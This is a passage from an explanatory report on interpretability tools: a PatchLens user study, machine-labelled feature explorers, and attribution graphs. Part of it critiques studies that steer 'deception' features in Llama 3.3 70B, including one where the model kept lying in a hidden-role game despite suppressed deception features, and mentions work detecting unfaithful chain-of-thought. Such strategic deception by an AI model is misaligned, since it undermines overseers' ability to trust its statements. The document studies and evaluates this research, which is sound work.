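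In the pilot, ten philosophy students from a later year of the summer school used the first complete version of PatchLens for two hours. Two of them lost confidence in it after prompts that ended in a space gave misleading output. Models like Llama usually treat a word and the space before it as a single token, so when a prompt already ends in a space, the model has to continue from an unusual point and may predict something quite different. A user who didn't notice the space could have reported the odd words as a discovery about the model. The developers changed PatchLens to clean up stray spaces automatically.

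Nine of the ten filled in a standard usability questionnaire, and the average score was 51.9 out of 100, where 68 is the usual benchmark for acceptable. Several had forgotten the difference between the logit lens and patching, although an instructor had explained both at the start. The developers expanded the tutorial in response, but declined a request to make the grid less crowded because its density lets users see a prediction develop across many layers at once.

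### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI but at least a moderate interest in it. They randomly assigned each person to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, the most widely used interactive tool for learning how language models are built. Transformer Explainer is a web page that runs GPT-2 and draws the flow of data through it as coloured bands (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Users can open each component to see the arithmetic, type their own text, and adjust how the software picks the next word. More than 490,000 people have used it.

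After exclusions, 61 people remained. The main results were:

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions correct, of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 | −1.22 (−2.78 to 0.34) |
| Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 | 0.16 (−0.33 to 0.65) |
| Median mental demand, 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 | Cliff's δ −0.38 (−0.61 to −0.12) |
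| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 | not reported |

Cliff's δ is the chance that a randomly chosen PatchLens user reports more mental demand than a randomly chosen Transformer Explainer user, minus the chance of the reverse. PatchLens users tended to report less mental demand, and the interval for δ excludes zero. The intervals for usability, engagement and ease of following the explanations include zero. Both tools scored below the usability benchmark, with PatchLens at 59.1.

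The knowledge result is inconclusive. The interval for the difference in scores ranges from almost three questions in favor of Transformer Explainer to a third of a question in favor of PatchLens. With 61 people, the study could reliably detect only a gap of 2.20 questions or more, and the observed gap was smaller. But the interval also includes gaps larger than 2.20, so the result doesn't show that the tools are equal.

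The size of the gap also depends on which questions and participants the researchers include. One question had answers phrased in terms of the model's "weights", a word that PatchLens's guided activities never use. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91. It shrinks to 0.54 when the analysis includes six people the researchers had excluded, mostly for changing their stated AI background until they qualified. Transformer Explainer stays ahead in every version, but its group also began with more interest in learning about AI.

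Participants took the test only after using a tool, and every group used one. Both groups scored much higher than the 3.25 out of 13 expected from guessing, but 52 of the 61 participants already used generative AI several times a week and may have known many of the answers beforehand.

### What earlier trials found

Transformer Explainer was a demanding comparison because it had already outperformed other teaching materials in a trial by its developers, Cho and colleagues. They gave each of 90 people with little knowledge of generative AI either Transformer Explainer, a blog post or a video series, followed by a seven-question quiz. Transformer Explainer users answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for both comparisons).

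That evidence also has weaknesses. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for the developers' tool, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values to about 0.04. After random assignment, the researchers excluded 38 of the 128 people for reasons such as failing simple questions about their assigned material or spending less than five minutes on it, so the remaining groups may have differed in motivation. People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as Transformer Explainer users did, but scored lower on the quiz.

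The results were less encouraging in a larger study, *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), which assigned 605 people to one of four AI topics and to an interactive tutorial, a static version of it, or no tutorial. The interactive tutorials improved scores on three topics, but on the fourth, language models, there were some declines in all three conditions. After the researchers adjusted for earlier scores across all topics, the interactive group had no statistically significant lead over either of the others.

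Lincroft and colleagues suggest that scores on language models may have fallen because of how the tutorial represented them. It let people hide a word in a sentence and see what the model would put there, but didn't show the model's internal states. This doesn't explain why scores also fell among people who had no tutorial. The second test contained additional questions, and if those were harder, scores would have fallen in every group.

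### Prompts people wrote for themselves

The tools differed most in what people typed. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch. Transformer Explainer users ran 27 different prompts, but they wrote only one from scratch and made the other 26 by adding words to the default sentence.

The comparison isn't entirely even. PatchLens can't display anything until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests that learners try one of their own. Transformer Explainer opens with an example already loaded, and nine of its 29 users never ran a prompt. The result also seems to conflict with Transformer Explainer's own trial, where users rated entering their own text among the most helpful features. But one of them praised "being able to add my own words", which could describe extending the default sentence.

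PatchLens users mostly took a pattern from the tutorial and filled it with new content. After an activity about landmarks, twelve people ran factual prompts such as "the capital of australia is". After another activity, which shows that the model has access only to what is in the prompt, one person tried "My favorite color is Purple. Wait, what is my favorite color?" Borrowing a pattern partly solves the workshop's problem, because it gives a novice something to vary and a reason to expect a particular result. Choosing a new capital city is still much easier than designing the set of comparisons that the "steward" prompt needed.

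### What the knowledge test asked

Lincroft and colleagues report accuracy for each of nine learning objectives, not for each question. PatchLens users did worst on three objectives, which four questions covered:

- A user gives a chatbot three labelled film reviews and then asks about a fourth. What changes inside the model? The examples become part of the input, and the weights stay the same.
- A model writes that it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. What does the percentage mean? It is generated text, like the rest of the sentence.
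- A chatbot explains why it gave an answer. What is the explanation? It is newly generated text, not a record of the model's internal steps.
- A chatbot with no search tool gives a correct answer. What did the model do? It generated the answer from patterns in its training and looked nothing up.

One wrong option for the last question was that the model applied "stored facts and rules it memorized during training". Using PatchLens could make that option more attractive, because someone who has seen "France" in a cell at layer 20 and then used the cell to change another prompt's answer has seen something that looks a lot like a stored fact. Researchers use similar language, and Heimersheim and Nanda write of a model's "factual recall machinery". The published results don't break down the wrong answers, so it is unknown whether PatchLens users chose this option more often.

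Participants also rated how well they could explain each objective. Lincroft and colleagues converted these ratings to percentages and found that PatchLens users rated themselves above their measured accuracy on six of the nine objectives, while Transformer Explainer users did so on one. This resembles the overconfidence that Kaur and colleagues saw among data scientists, but it is weak evidence. Treating a rating of 3 out of 5 as 50% accuracy is only a convention. Both groups also gave similar ratings, so most of the contrast comes from the difference in their test scores and is as uncertain as that difference.

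None of the 13 questions covered the grid or what a patch shows, because people in both groups had to be able to answer them. The questions therefore didn't measure whether a person could read a PatchLens display, which is a separate skill from knowing terms such as "weights". To measure misreading, researchers could show people the patched Colosseum run and ask whether layer 20 would also matter for the Louvre. The correct answer would be that it's impossible to know from that patch.

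The only evidence on how people read the grid comes from their written comments. Among PatchLens users, 38% mentioned difficulty understanding what the rows, layers, cells or values meant, while 24% of Transformer Explainer users had difficulty understanding its display. Lincroft and colleagues nevertheless conclude that PatchLens users struggled with the interface rather than the material, since they complained more often about navigation (34% against 10%) and less often about jargon (9% against 45%). But someone who doesn't know what a cell means may not understand the material either. The comments were also hard to categorize. The two researchers who sorted them had an agreement score of 0.47, where 1 is perfect, before they discussed their differences. One participant wrote of patching, "I don't think I got it to work", which could mean that the drag failed or that the patch worked but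 left the answer unchanged.

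## Feature explorers and machine-written labels

Each cell of the PatchLens grid holds a word from the model's own vocabulary. A feature explorer shows short English labels instead, and another language model wrote almost all of them. Neuronpedia has tens of millions of features, far more than people could label or check by hand.

The features come from sparse autoencoders that companies and individual researchers train on open-weight models and publish. Google's *Gemma Scope* covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models. It also includes transcoders, which imitate an MLP's calculation rather than reconstruct an activation as sparse autoencoders do. Neuronpedia hosts this set alongside Alibaba's Qwen Scope and many sets by individuals, such as David Chanin's for Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.

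### What a feature page shows

A feature *fires* on a token when its entry in the SAE's list for that token is above zero. A feature page most prominently shows the excerpts in which the feature fired most strongly, with each word shaded by how strongly the feature fired on it. For the camera feature described earlier, the excerpts are about lenses and apertures.

The page also lists the words that the feature promotes. Software multiplies the feature's direction $d$ by the model's output matrix, giving $d\,W_U$, and picks the words with the highest scores. This is the logit lens applied to a feature, so the list leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature's output. About two thirds of the model's layers come after the camera feature.

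A feature's page also shows a label, sometimes with a score. The camera feature has two labels. If "lens" is right, the feature should fire on "contact lens" but need not fire on "aperture". If the longer label about camera equipment is right, the reverse should be true. On some pages, a user can check by typing in both phrases, and can also turn the feature up or down and read the altered output. In one release of features linked to misbehaviour, Neuronpedia enabled both functions for Llama 3.1 8B but listed neither for Qwen 2.5 7B, so users of the Qwen pages could read the labels but not test them on the site.

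### How software writes a label

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a group that develops open-source AI tools, described a typical procedure:

1. Run the model over a large collection of text and save excerpts in which the feature fires.
2. Pick ten to forty excerpts and mark the tokens on which it fired. In one example the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye".
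3. Ask a language model what the marked tokens have in common. In this case, they are all parts of idioms.

Using Llama 3.1 to label 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. EleutherAI found these labels similar to those a team member wrote for 35 features, so the problems with the labels are not unique to machines.

When the labelling model was given only excerpts with the strongest firings, its labels were too narrow to fit the weaker ones. Labels based on excerpts from the whole range of strengths did better. A person who reads only the top excerpts on a feature page has the same narrow sample. Giving the labelling model more information, such as the promoted words, did not clearly improve the scores and often made the labels vaguer.

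### What the scores measure

EleutherAI treats a label as a prediction of when the feature will fire. The label's *recall* is the share of firings it covers, and its *precision* is the share of matching text on which the feature fires. For example, a feature might fire on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would have perfect recall but poor precision, because the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word. The narrower label "stop after don't" would have perfect precision but poor recall, because it leaves out "won't stop".

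Researchers have several ways to score a label, and in most of them a language model does the judging:

| Method | What happens | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A model predicts from the label how strongly the feature fires on each token | Favours labels that are too broad |
| Detection | A model picks out the excerpts in which the feature fires | Random excerpts are easy to reject |
| Fuzzing | A model judges whether the right tokens in an excerpt are marked | In EleutherAI's tests, the model failed to notice wrong markings |
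| Generation | A model writes new texts from the label, and software checks whether the feature fires | The new texts may all be of one kind |
| Intervention | A model judges the effect of changing the feature | Doesn't test when the feature fires |

Detection can give a high score to a label that is too broad, such as "the word stop" for a feature that fires on only a tenth of the "stop"s in ordinary text. EleutherAI's test for each feature uses 50 excerpts in which the feature fires and 20 random ones in which it doesn't. A judge given this label will accept all 50 and reject the 20 random excerpts, since few random excerpts contain "stop", so the label scores close to 100%. EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. When it tried generation instead, a significant fraction of labels led to texts that did not activate the feature, either because the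 labels were too broad or because the model writing the texts was not good enough.

A label can also correctly describe when a feature fires but misdescribe or omit its effect on the output. EleutherAI found a feature in a Pythia model that fires on assorted function words and punctuation. The labelling model could find no pattern in the excerpts, but the feature promoted words like "her", "she" and "herself", so the best description is that it promotes female pronouns. Scores based on where a feature fires can't measure the quality of that description, which covers only the feature's effect on the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a later paper from the group, introduced intervention scoring and found that it explained features that the other methods missed.

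A convincing label is also weak evidence that the model has learned anything. According to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained models. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similar problem in image highlighting seven years earlier.

### Why the top examples can mislead

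Suppose a feature is labeled "harmful requests", and every excerpt on its page is a harmful request. If the feature fires on a user's new prompt, how likely is that prompt to contain a harmful request?

The page doesn't give enough information to say. With invented numbers, let the concept occur in 1 of every 1,000 tokens, and let the feature fire on 70% of those tokens and on 0.2% of all the others. In a million tokens:

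| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Concept absent | 1,998 | 997,002 | 999,000 |

The feature fires 2,698 times, and the concept is present in 700 of those cases:

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.7}{0.001 \times 0.7 + 0.999 \times 0.002} \approx 26\%$$

So about three in four firings are unrelated to the label, although the feature is 350 times as likely to fire on the concept as on anything else. If the strongest firings are all among the 700 that match the label, every excerpt on a page showing the top 20 will match it too. In EleutherAI's terms, the label has 70% precision and 26% recall.

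How much this matters depends on what the user wants. Someone using the feature to flag harmful prompts will get mostly false alarms unless they ignore weak firings. It may matter less to a user who wants to know what the model relies on, because weak activity often has little effect. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Goodfire, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The study tested neurons, though, and SAE features may behave differently.

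The same study shows how much a score depends on the test. A judge given a written description of a neuron could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was again with random text. A harder test disabled the neuron and substituted the activity a model predicted from the description. At high activation levels, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. That is better evidence, because a description that missed the important firings would have done badly.

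### Features that miss matching text

In the invented example, the feature also did not fire on 300 tokens where the concept was present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens with real features. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts in which a feature fired and asked it to write ten similar texts. They then calculated the share of new texts that made the feature fire, which they call the feature's *sensitivity*.

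They did not show GPT-4.1-mini the feature's label, so a bad label could not lower the result. When they included labels in early trials, the new texts activated the features less often. After reading samples, they suspected some labels were too general.

The main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 fired on more than half of the new texts, but 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Even with a perfect label, a user who expected one of those 23 features to fire on such a text would usually be wrong. To check that the new texts were fair, the researchers mixed texts that had failed to activate a feature with real excerpts and rated them all without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's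 excerpts, against 83% of the real ones.

Those 82 features are 6% of the high-scoring ones, but the rate among all features could differ. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 features and dropped almost 8,000, mainly because they fired too rarely or stopped firing when the excerpt was shortened. The remaining features are probably simpler than average. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. One known cause is that a specific feature can fire in place of a general one. For example, a "math" feature may not fire on a passage about algebra because an "algebra" feature fires instead.

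So if a user types in a harmful request and the "harmful requests" feature doesn't activate, the model may still have recognised the request as harmful. The study is also an example of what public tools make possible. Its first author was a student at the Harker School, a secondary school in California, and the second had no institutional affiliation. They used Neuronpedia's programming interface for their first experiments.

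### A neuron that writes "John"

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, gives an example of a label that misses what a neuron contributes. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the model's prediction on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's machine-written description, which covers when it activates, does not mention John.

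The neuron's arithmetic helps to explain how a label can miss this. In recent models such as Llama and Qwen, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers,

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u$$

and the neuron adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its fixed direction. The number $g$ acts as a gate. When it is well below zero, SiLU makes it almost zero and the neuron adds almost nothing. When the gate is open, $u$ can still be negative, and the neuron then adds the reverse of $w$. Neuron 2760's gate is open only when its activation is negative. It therefore adds $-w$, and that is the direction that promotes "John".

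Someone who searched the labels for "John" would not find this neuron. If they found it another way and increased its activation, they would add $+w$, which should make "John" less likely. The label describes only when the neuron activates, so it isn't exactly false, but a reader who takes it as a summary of what the neuron does will be wrong about its effect on the output.

This example covers one neuron, and Shone and Dunlap's broader results are encouraging. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, so a neuron's output may be easier to describe than what activates it. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) addresses the problem of signs by showing separate examples for each of the four combinations of positive and negative $g$ and $u$, which can have quite different functions. The explorer is intended for interpretability researchers,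 and it takes more effort to read than a single label.

### Explorers that label by effect

Explorers now cover other parts of the model too. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin announced pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). Other explorers label a unit by what happens when someone changes it, rather than by when it fires.

The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons is turned up and then down. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 of layer 7 was turned up.

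Calling that neuron the smallpox neuron would be a mistake. The first push adds a vector 1.25 times as long as the residual stream's typical length at that layer, far more than a single neuron normally contributes. If the reply is gibberish, the software tries weaker pushes, down to half the typical length. Pushes this strong should be compared with pushes in random directions, but the published method doesn't include that comparison. The site is unusually open about other limits. It notes that a neuron may act differently on other prompts, that about a third of replies under strong pushes change when only the batch of prompts changes, and that Claude Haiku wrote the labels and no human has checked them.

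*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, used a stricter test for features. For each feature, a language model compared 72 steered replies, in six groups of 12, with 36 unsteered ones and described the change. The researchers kept a feature only if at least 10 of the 12 replies showed the effect in two or more groups, then inspected every remaining feature themselves. This takes far more work per feature than reading excerpts, but the resulting label describes an effect the feature had on the model's replies.

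### Steering "deception" in Llama 3.3 70B

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) drew a much bigger conclusion from feature labels. They work at AE Studio, a company that made neither the model nor the features in the steering experiment.

The researchers first tested seven proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A prompt told each model to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. The models were then asked about any direct subjective experience, and they claimed to have some in 66% to 100% of trials. Six of the models almost never did so after three control prompts. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, claimed experience in every trial even without a preparatory prompt.

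Such claims could be role-play, and Berg and colleagues used steering to test this. They chose features from Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the same self-focus prompt, they asked the model to answer as honestly as possible whether it was subjectively conscious. In each trial they picked two to four of the features at random and either suppressed or amplified them. The model said yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of 50 trials with them amplified. Six features tested one at a time showed the same pattern.

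If the claims of experience were role-play, amplifying role-play should have produced more of them. Berg and colleagues concluded that the result, taken at face value, implies that the models may be role-playing when they *deny* having experience, though they also wrote that they do not claim current models are conscious. A summary on AE Studio's website described the results as the opposite of the role-play hypothesis. The headline in The Decoder, an AI news site, was that models report subjective experience most when role-play is reduced.

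All of these statements assume that turning down a feature labelled "deception" makes the model less deceptive. Berg and colleagues ran several checks:

| Measure | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of experience after the self-focus prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Claims after each of the three control prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA, 817 questions about common misconceptions | 44% | 20% |
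| Toxicity, rated 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Political bias, rated 1 to 5 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Violent, sexual and self-harm content, rated 1 to 5 | 1.00 to 1.05 | 1.00 to 1.10 |

The TruthfulQA result is their best evidence that the labels are accurate, because it concerns honesty on unrelated questions. But they give no score for the model without steering, so the gap could mean that suppression made the model more truthful, or that amplification made its answers worse and suppression did nothing.

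Berg and colleagues take the zeros after the control prompts as evidence that the features don't simply switch off the model's training to deny consciousness, since the denials would then have disappeared there too. This is fair, but if those denials are a performance, suppressing deception should also have ended at least some of them after the control prompts. Both claims can be true only if the model had no experience to report until the self-focus prompt, and the experiment gives no independent reason to think so.

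The last three rows of the table are meant to rule out a general loosening of safety training. Most ratings were at or near the lowest possible value when the features were suppressed, so there was no sign of loosening. But toxicity doubled when the features were amplified, which suggests that they affect more than honesty.

Some of the amplified answers suggest a simpler explanation. In one, the model calls itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it calls its words a fabrication. Amplifying a feature that fires on texts about pretence might make the model talk about pretence without making it lie. One of the six features has a label about concealing an artificial nature. Amplifying that feature could easily make the model more likely to bring up artificial natures, and so to say that it's a machine. The label could then be accurate about when the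 feature fires but misleading about what it causes, as with the "John" neuron.

### Tests and critiques of the result

*The Secret Agenda* (2025), published a month before Berg and colleagues' study, tested whether steering Goodfire features could stop the same model from lying. In a game of hidden roles, Llama 3.3 70B played the "Slugmaster" and told the other players "I am a Snail". It kept lying when the researchers turned down features with labels about deception. One of these, labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", was also among the six features in Berg and colleagues' study. Setting it to −1 or +1, beyond the ±0.6 limit in that study, did not change the lie. The researchers concluded that the SAE may not capture strategic dishonesty or that the automatic labels may be inaccurate.

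This is the most direct evidence against reading the labels literally, but it doesn't refute the steering result. Other features may have sustained the lie, as backup attention heads compensate for a disabled one. A model may also use different mechanisms to deceive opponents in a game than to give a false account of itself.

Others have proposed explanations that don't require dishonesty. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that the model draws on the many human descriptions of inner life in its training data and doesn't represent this as a performance, so the deception features aren't involved. Berg and colleagues list the same possibility among their limitations. It would explain why the model still makes the claims when the features are suppressed, but not why it stops making them when the features are amplified.

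*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Keeling, 2026) found that safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests reversed the effect, as did adding a "consciousness" direction. So interventions with no connection to deception can also make a model assert that it is conscious. The steering may plausibly be acting on the trained denial, despite the near-floor ratings for violent and sexual content, because the denial may depend on different parts of the model from other safety behaviour. The labels can't show which of these explanations is right.

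No published study appears to have repeated the steering experiment with random features, and Berg and colleagues report no such control, though it would not have been hard to add. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) compared its ten most frequent deception features with 100 random groups of ten features. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* also matched its random controls for coherence, so that a feature would not stand out merely because it damaged the text less.

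A few additional runs would go a long way towards settling the matter:

- **No steering.** Unsteered scores on the consciousness question and on TruthfulQA would show whether suppression, amplification or both had an effect.
- **Random features.** If many random sets of equal strength and coherence also move the answers towards 96% or 16%, the labels are irrelevant.
- **A reversed question.** Ask "Are you without subjective experience in this moment?" If suppression still produces "yes", the features affect agreement and not self-report.
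- **Features about machines.** If amplifying features for software or robots also produces denials, the change of topic is enough to explain them.
- **A lie with a known answer.** Steer the same features at the same strengths while the model has a reason to lie about a checkable fact. If it lies just as often, "deception" is the wrong name for what they do.

The weights of Llama 3.3 70B are public and Neuronpedia lists a set of features for it, so people outside AE Studio could run all five.

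## Attribution graphs opened to everyone

Attribution graphs are meant to show how features combine to produce an answer, which a feature page can't do because it covers one feature at a time. The graphs trace estimated influences from the words of a prompt through the features to the next word. Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025 with studies of its own models, whose weights are private. On 29 May it released circuit-tracer, a free library that makes these graphs for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia opened a page where visitors could type a prompt and get a graph without writing code.

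Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues write in *circuit-tracer* (2025) that they wanted to make the method accessible "regardless of technical experience or compute availability". Anthropic cautioned in its release announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), that the graphs only "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. Lin reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) that users made almost 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks.

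### Building a graph for one prompt

Neuronpedia's page opens on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B correctly continues with "Austin". The model might have learned a direct association between the two cities, or it might use two steps, first identifying Texas as the state containing Dallas and then Austin as the capital of Texas.

To draw the graph, circuit-tracer first replaces each MLP with a transcoder, which imitates the MLP's calculation using a few active features at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates the MLP in one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can also contribute to the imitated output of every later layer, so the imitation of layer $\ell$ is

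$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

where $a_k$ lists the feature activations at layer $k$ and $W_{k \to \ell}$ converts them into a contribution to layer $\ell$.

The imitation is far from perfect. In *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder. The altered model's top next-word prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, although the test excluded prompts on which the original was very confident.

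The software closes this gap by adding back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position. The remainder appears in the graph as an *error node*, which has outgoing links but no incoming ones and no interpretation. The software also holds two things fixed at their values from the original run, namely how much each attention head draws from each earlier position and the scaling factors in the normalisation. The input to any feature $t$ is then a plain sum over the nodes $s$ that feed it:

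$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of that activation changes the target's input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting "Austin" has an input of 10. Features about Texas supply 4, features about capitals 3, the word "Dallas" 1, and error nodes the other 2.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the software prunes the graph. It divides each link by the total input to its target, ignoring minus signs, and collects these shares in a matrix $M$. In the example, the Texas link gets 0.4. The strength of a two-link path is the product of its shares, and $M^2$ adds these up for every pair of nodes. The total influence over paths of all lengths is

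$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the *circuit-tracer* package keeps the nodes with the most influence on the predicted word until they account for 80% of the total.

Users do the last step by hand. They read the example texts and the machine-written label for each remaining feature, group features that seem to do the same job into a *supernode*, and name it. In the Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues link to, the supernode "Texas" contains six features from layers 4 to 20, all active at the word "Dallas". The finished diagram runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", which suggests that the model does take the two-step route.

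### Conclusions that a graph doesn't support

With the error nodes in place, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features explain the output, because the error nodes would make the outputs match even if the transcoder captured nothing.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two scores. *Completeness* is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or words rather than errors. *Replacement* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt, and it falls quickly as chains get longer. If features and words supply 80% of every node's input, completeness is 0.8, but only 64% of the influence traces back over two links and 41% over four. On one prompt, a graph with cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a graph with per-layer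 transcoders, the kind Neuronpedia uses by default for Gemma, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

The replacement and completeness scores can also diverge when a model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a fact in a model but kept the old transcoders. On prompts about that fact, it reports a median fall of about 0.3 in replacement but only 0.06 in completeness, because the error nodes absorbed what the transcoders could no longer explain.

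A pruned graph may look complete because nothing marks the missing parts. For one prompt in *Circuit Tracing*, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. Sometimes the graph lacks the part that matters. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

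Because attention is held fixed, a graph shows what information moved between words but not why it moved. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose "B", which was 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question and didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. A reader could easily conclude that the model had just copied a letter. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. A familiar name switches off Haiku's "can't answer" features, and a graph of its answer won't show that they would otherwise have been active.

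A person decides which features go into a supernode called "Texas", even though it can look like a single thing inside the model. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that means "say 'during'", using twelve prompts that Haiku completes with that word, and found no single feature that was active on all twelve. A feature's name can also be wrong. Working from example texts, the same researchers mistook a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They could discover this mistake because they could run every two-digit sum through the model, a check that isn't possible for every sentence about Texas.

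Graphs with cross-layer transcoders can also make a calculation look shorter than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a toy network that computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)" in two layers, with the second using the results of the first. The transcoder reproduced every output in a single step, as a lookup table. Training favors this because a feature that is already active can write to later layers with little extra penalty.

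The researchers then compared transcoders for Gemma 2 2B in a post on the forum LessWrong. The cross-layer transcoders attributed nearly all the influence to the first two layers, while the per-layer ones spread it fairly evenly. This is only indirect evidence, since nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. One commenter thought the post's main example from Gemma might reflect a single missed feature. The researchers replied that missed intermediate features were exactly the problem.

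Perhaps the easiest mistake is to treat a link as a tested cause, and specialists' wording encourages it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines links as "causal contributions between nodes", and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) says a graph captures "causal flow". These descriptions are true by construction within the substitute model, but *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, points out that an internally consistent graph "might still mis-predict what happens in the original model".

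### Testing a link

In the invented example, the graph predicts that removing the Texas features will lower the input to the "Austin" feature from 10 to 6, apart from indirect effects through other features. To test this, a researcher removes the Texas features in the real model and measures the input to "Austin". If it barely changes, the link was wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues ran many tests of this kind and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's estimated influence on another feature and its measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse after several. A test on the sum 36 + 59 succeeded only partly. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku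 answered 91.

To test the Dallas graph, Hanna and colleagues set the Texas features to −4 times their normal values and set California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, to 10 times theirs. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of California, so this is good evidence that Gemma uses some representation of the state. But the researchers changed whole groups of features by large amounts and looked at the final answer, so the experiment didn't test any individual link in the graph.

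Neuronpedia added steering to the graph page on 6 August 2025, ten weeks after the release. Users had already made more than 7,000 graphs, but until then they had to write code to test one. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), Lin demonstrated the new controls on the Dallas prompt. Suppressing "Texas" changed the answer to "Albany", the capital of New York, and suppressing "capital" changed it to "Texas". He called this strong evidence for the two-step route but not proof. Steering was not yet available for Qwen3-4B, the other model on the page.

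### When removing one feature activates another

The sum used to compute each link assumes that an intervention doesn't change which features are active. Li (2026) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, using TopK SAEs, which score every feature, keep the $k$ highest scores and set the rest to zero.

Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so the third is inactive. Removing a feature in the layer below lowers the second score to 2.8. The second feature then becomes inactive, and the third becomes active at 2.9. A standard graph predicts only that the second feature will fall from 3.0 to 2.8.

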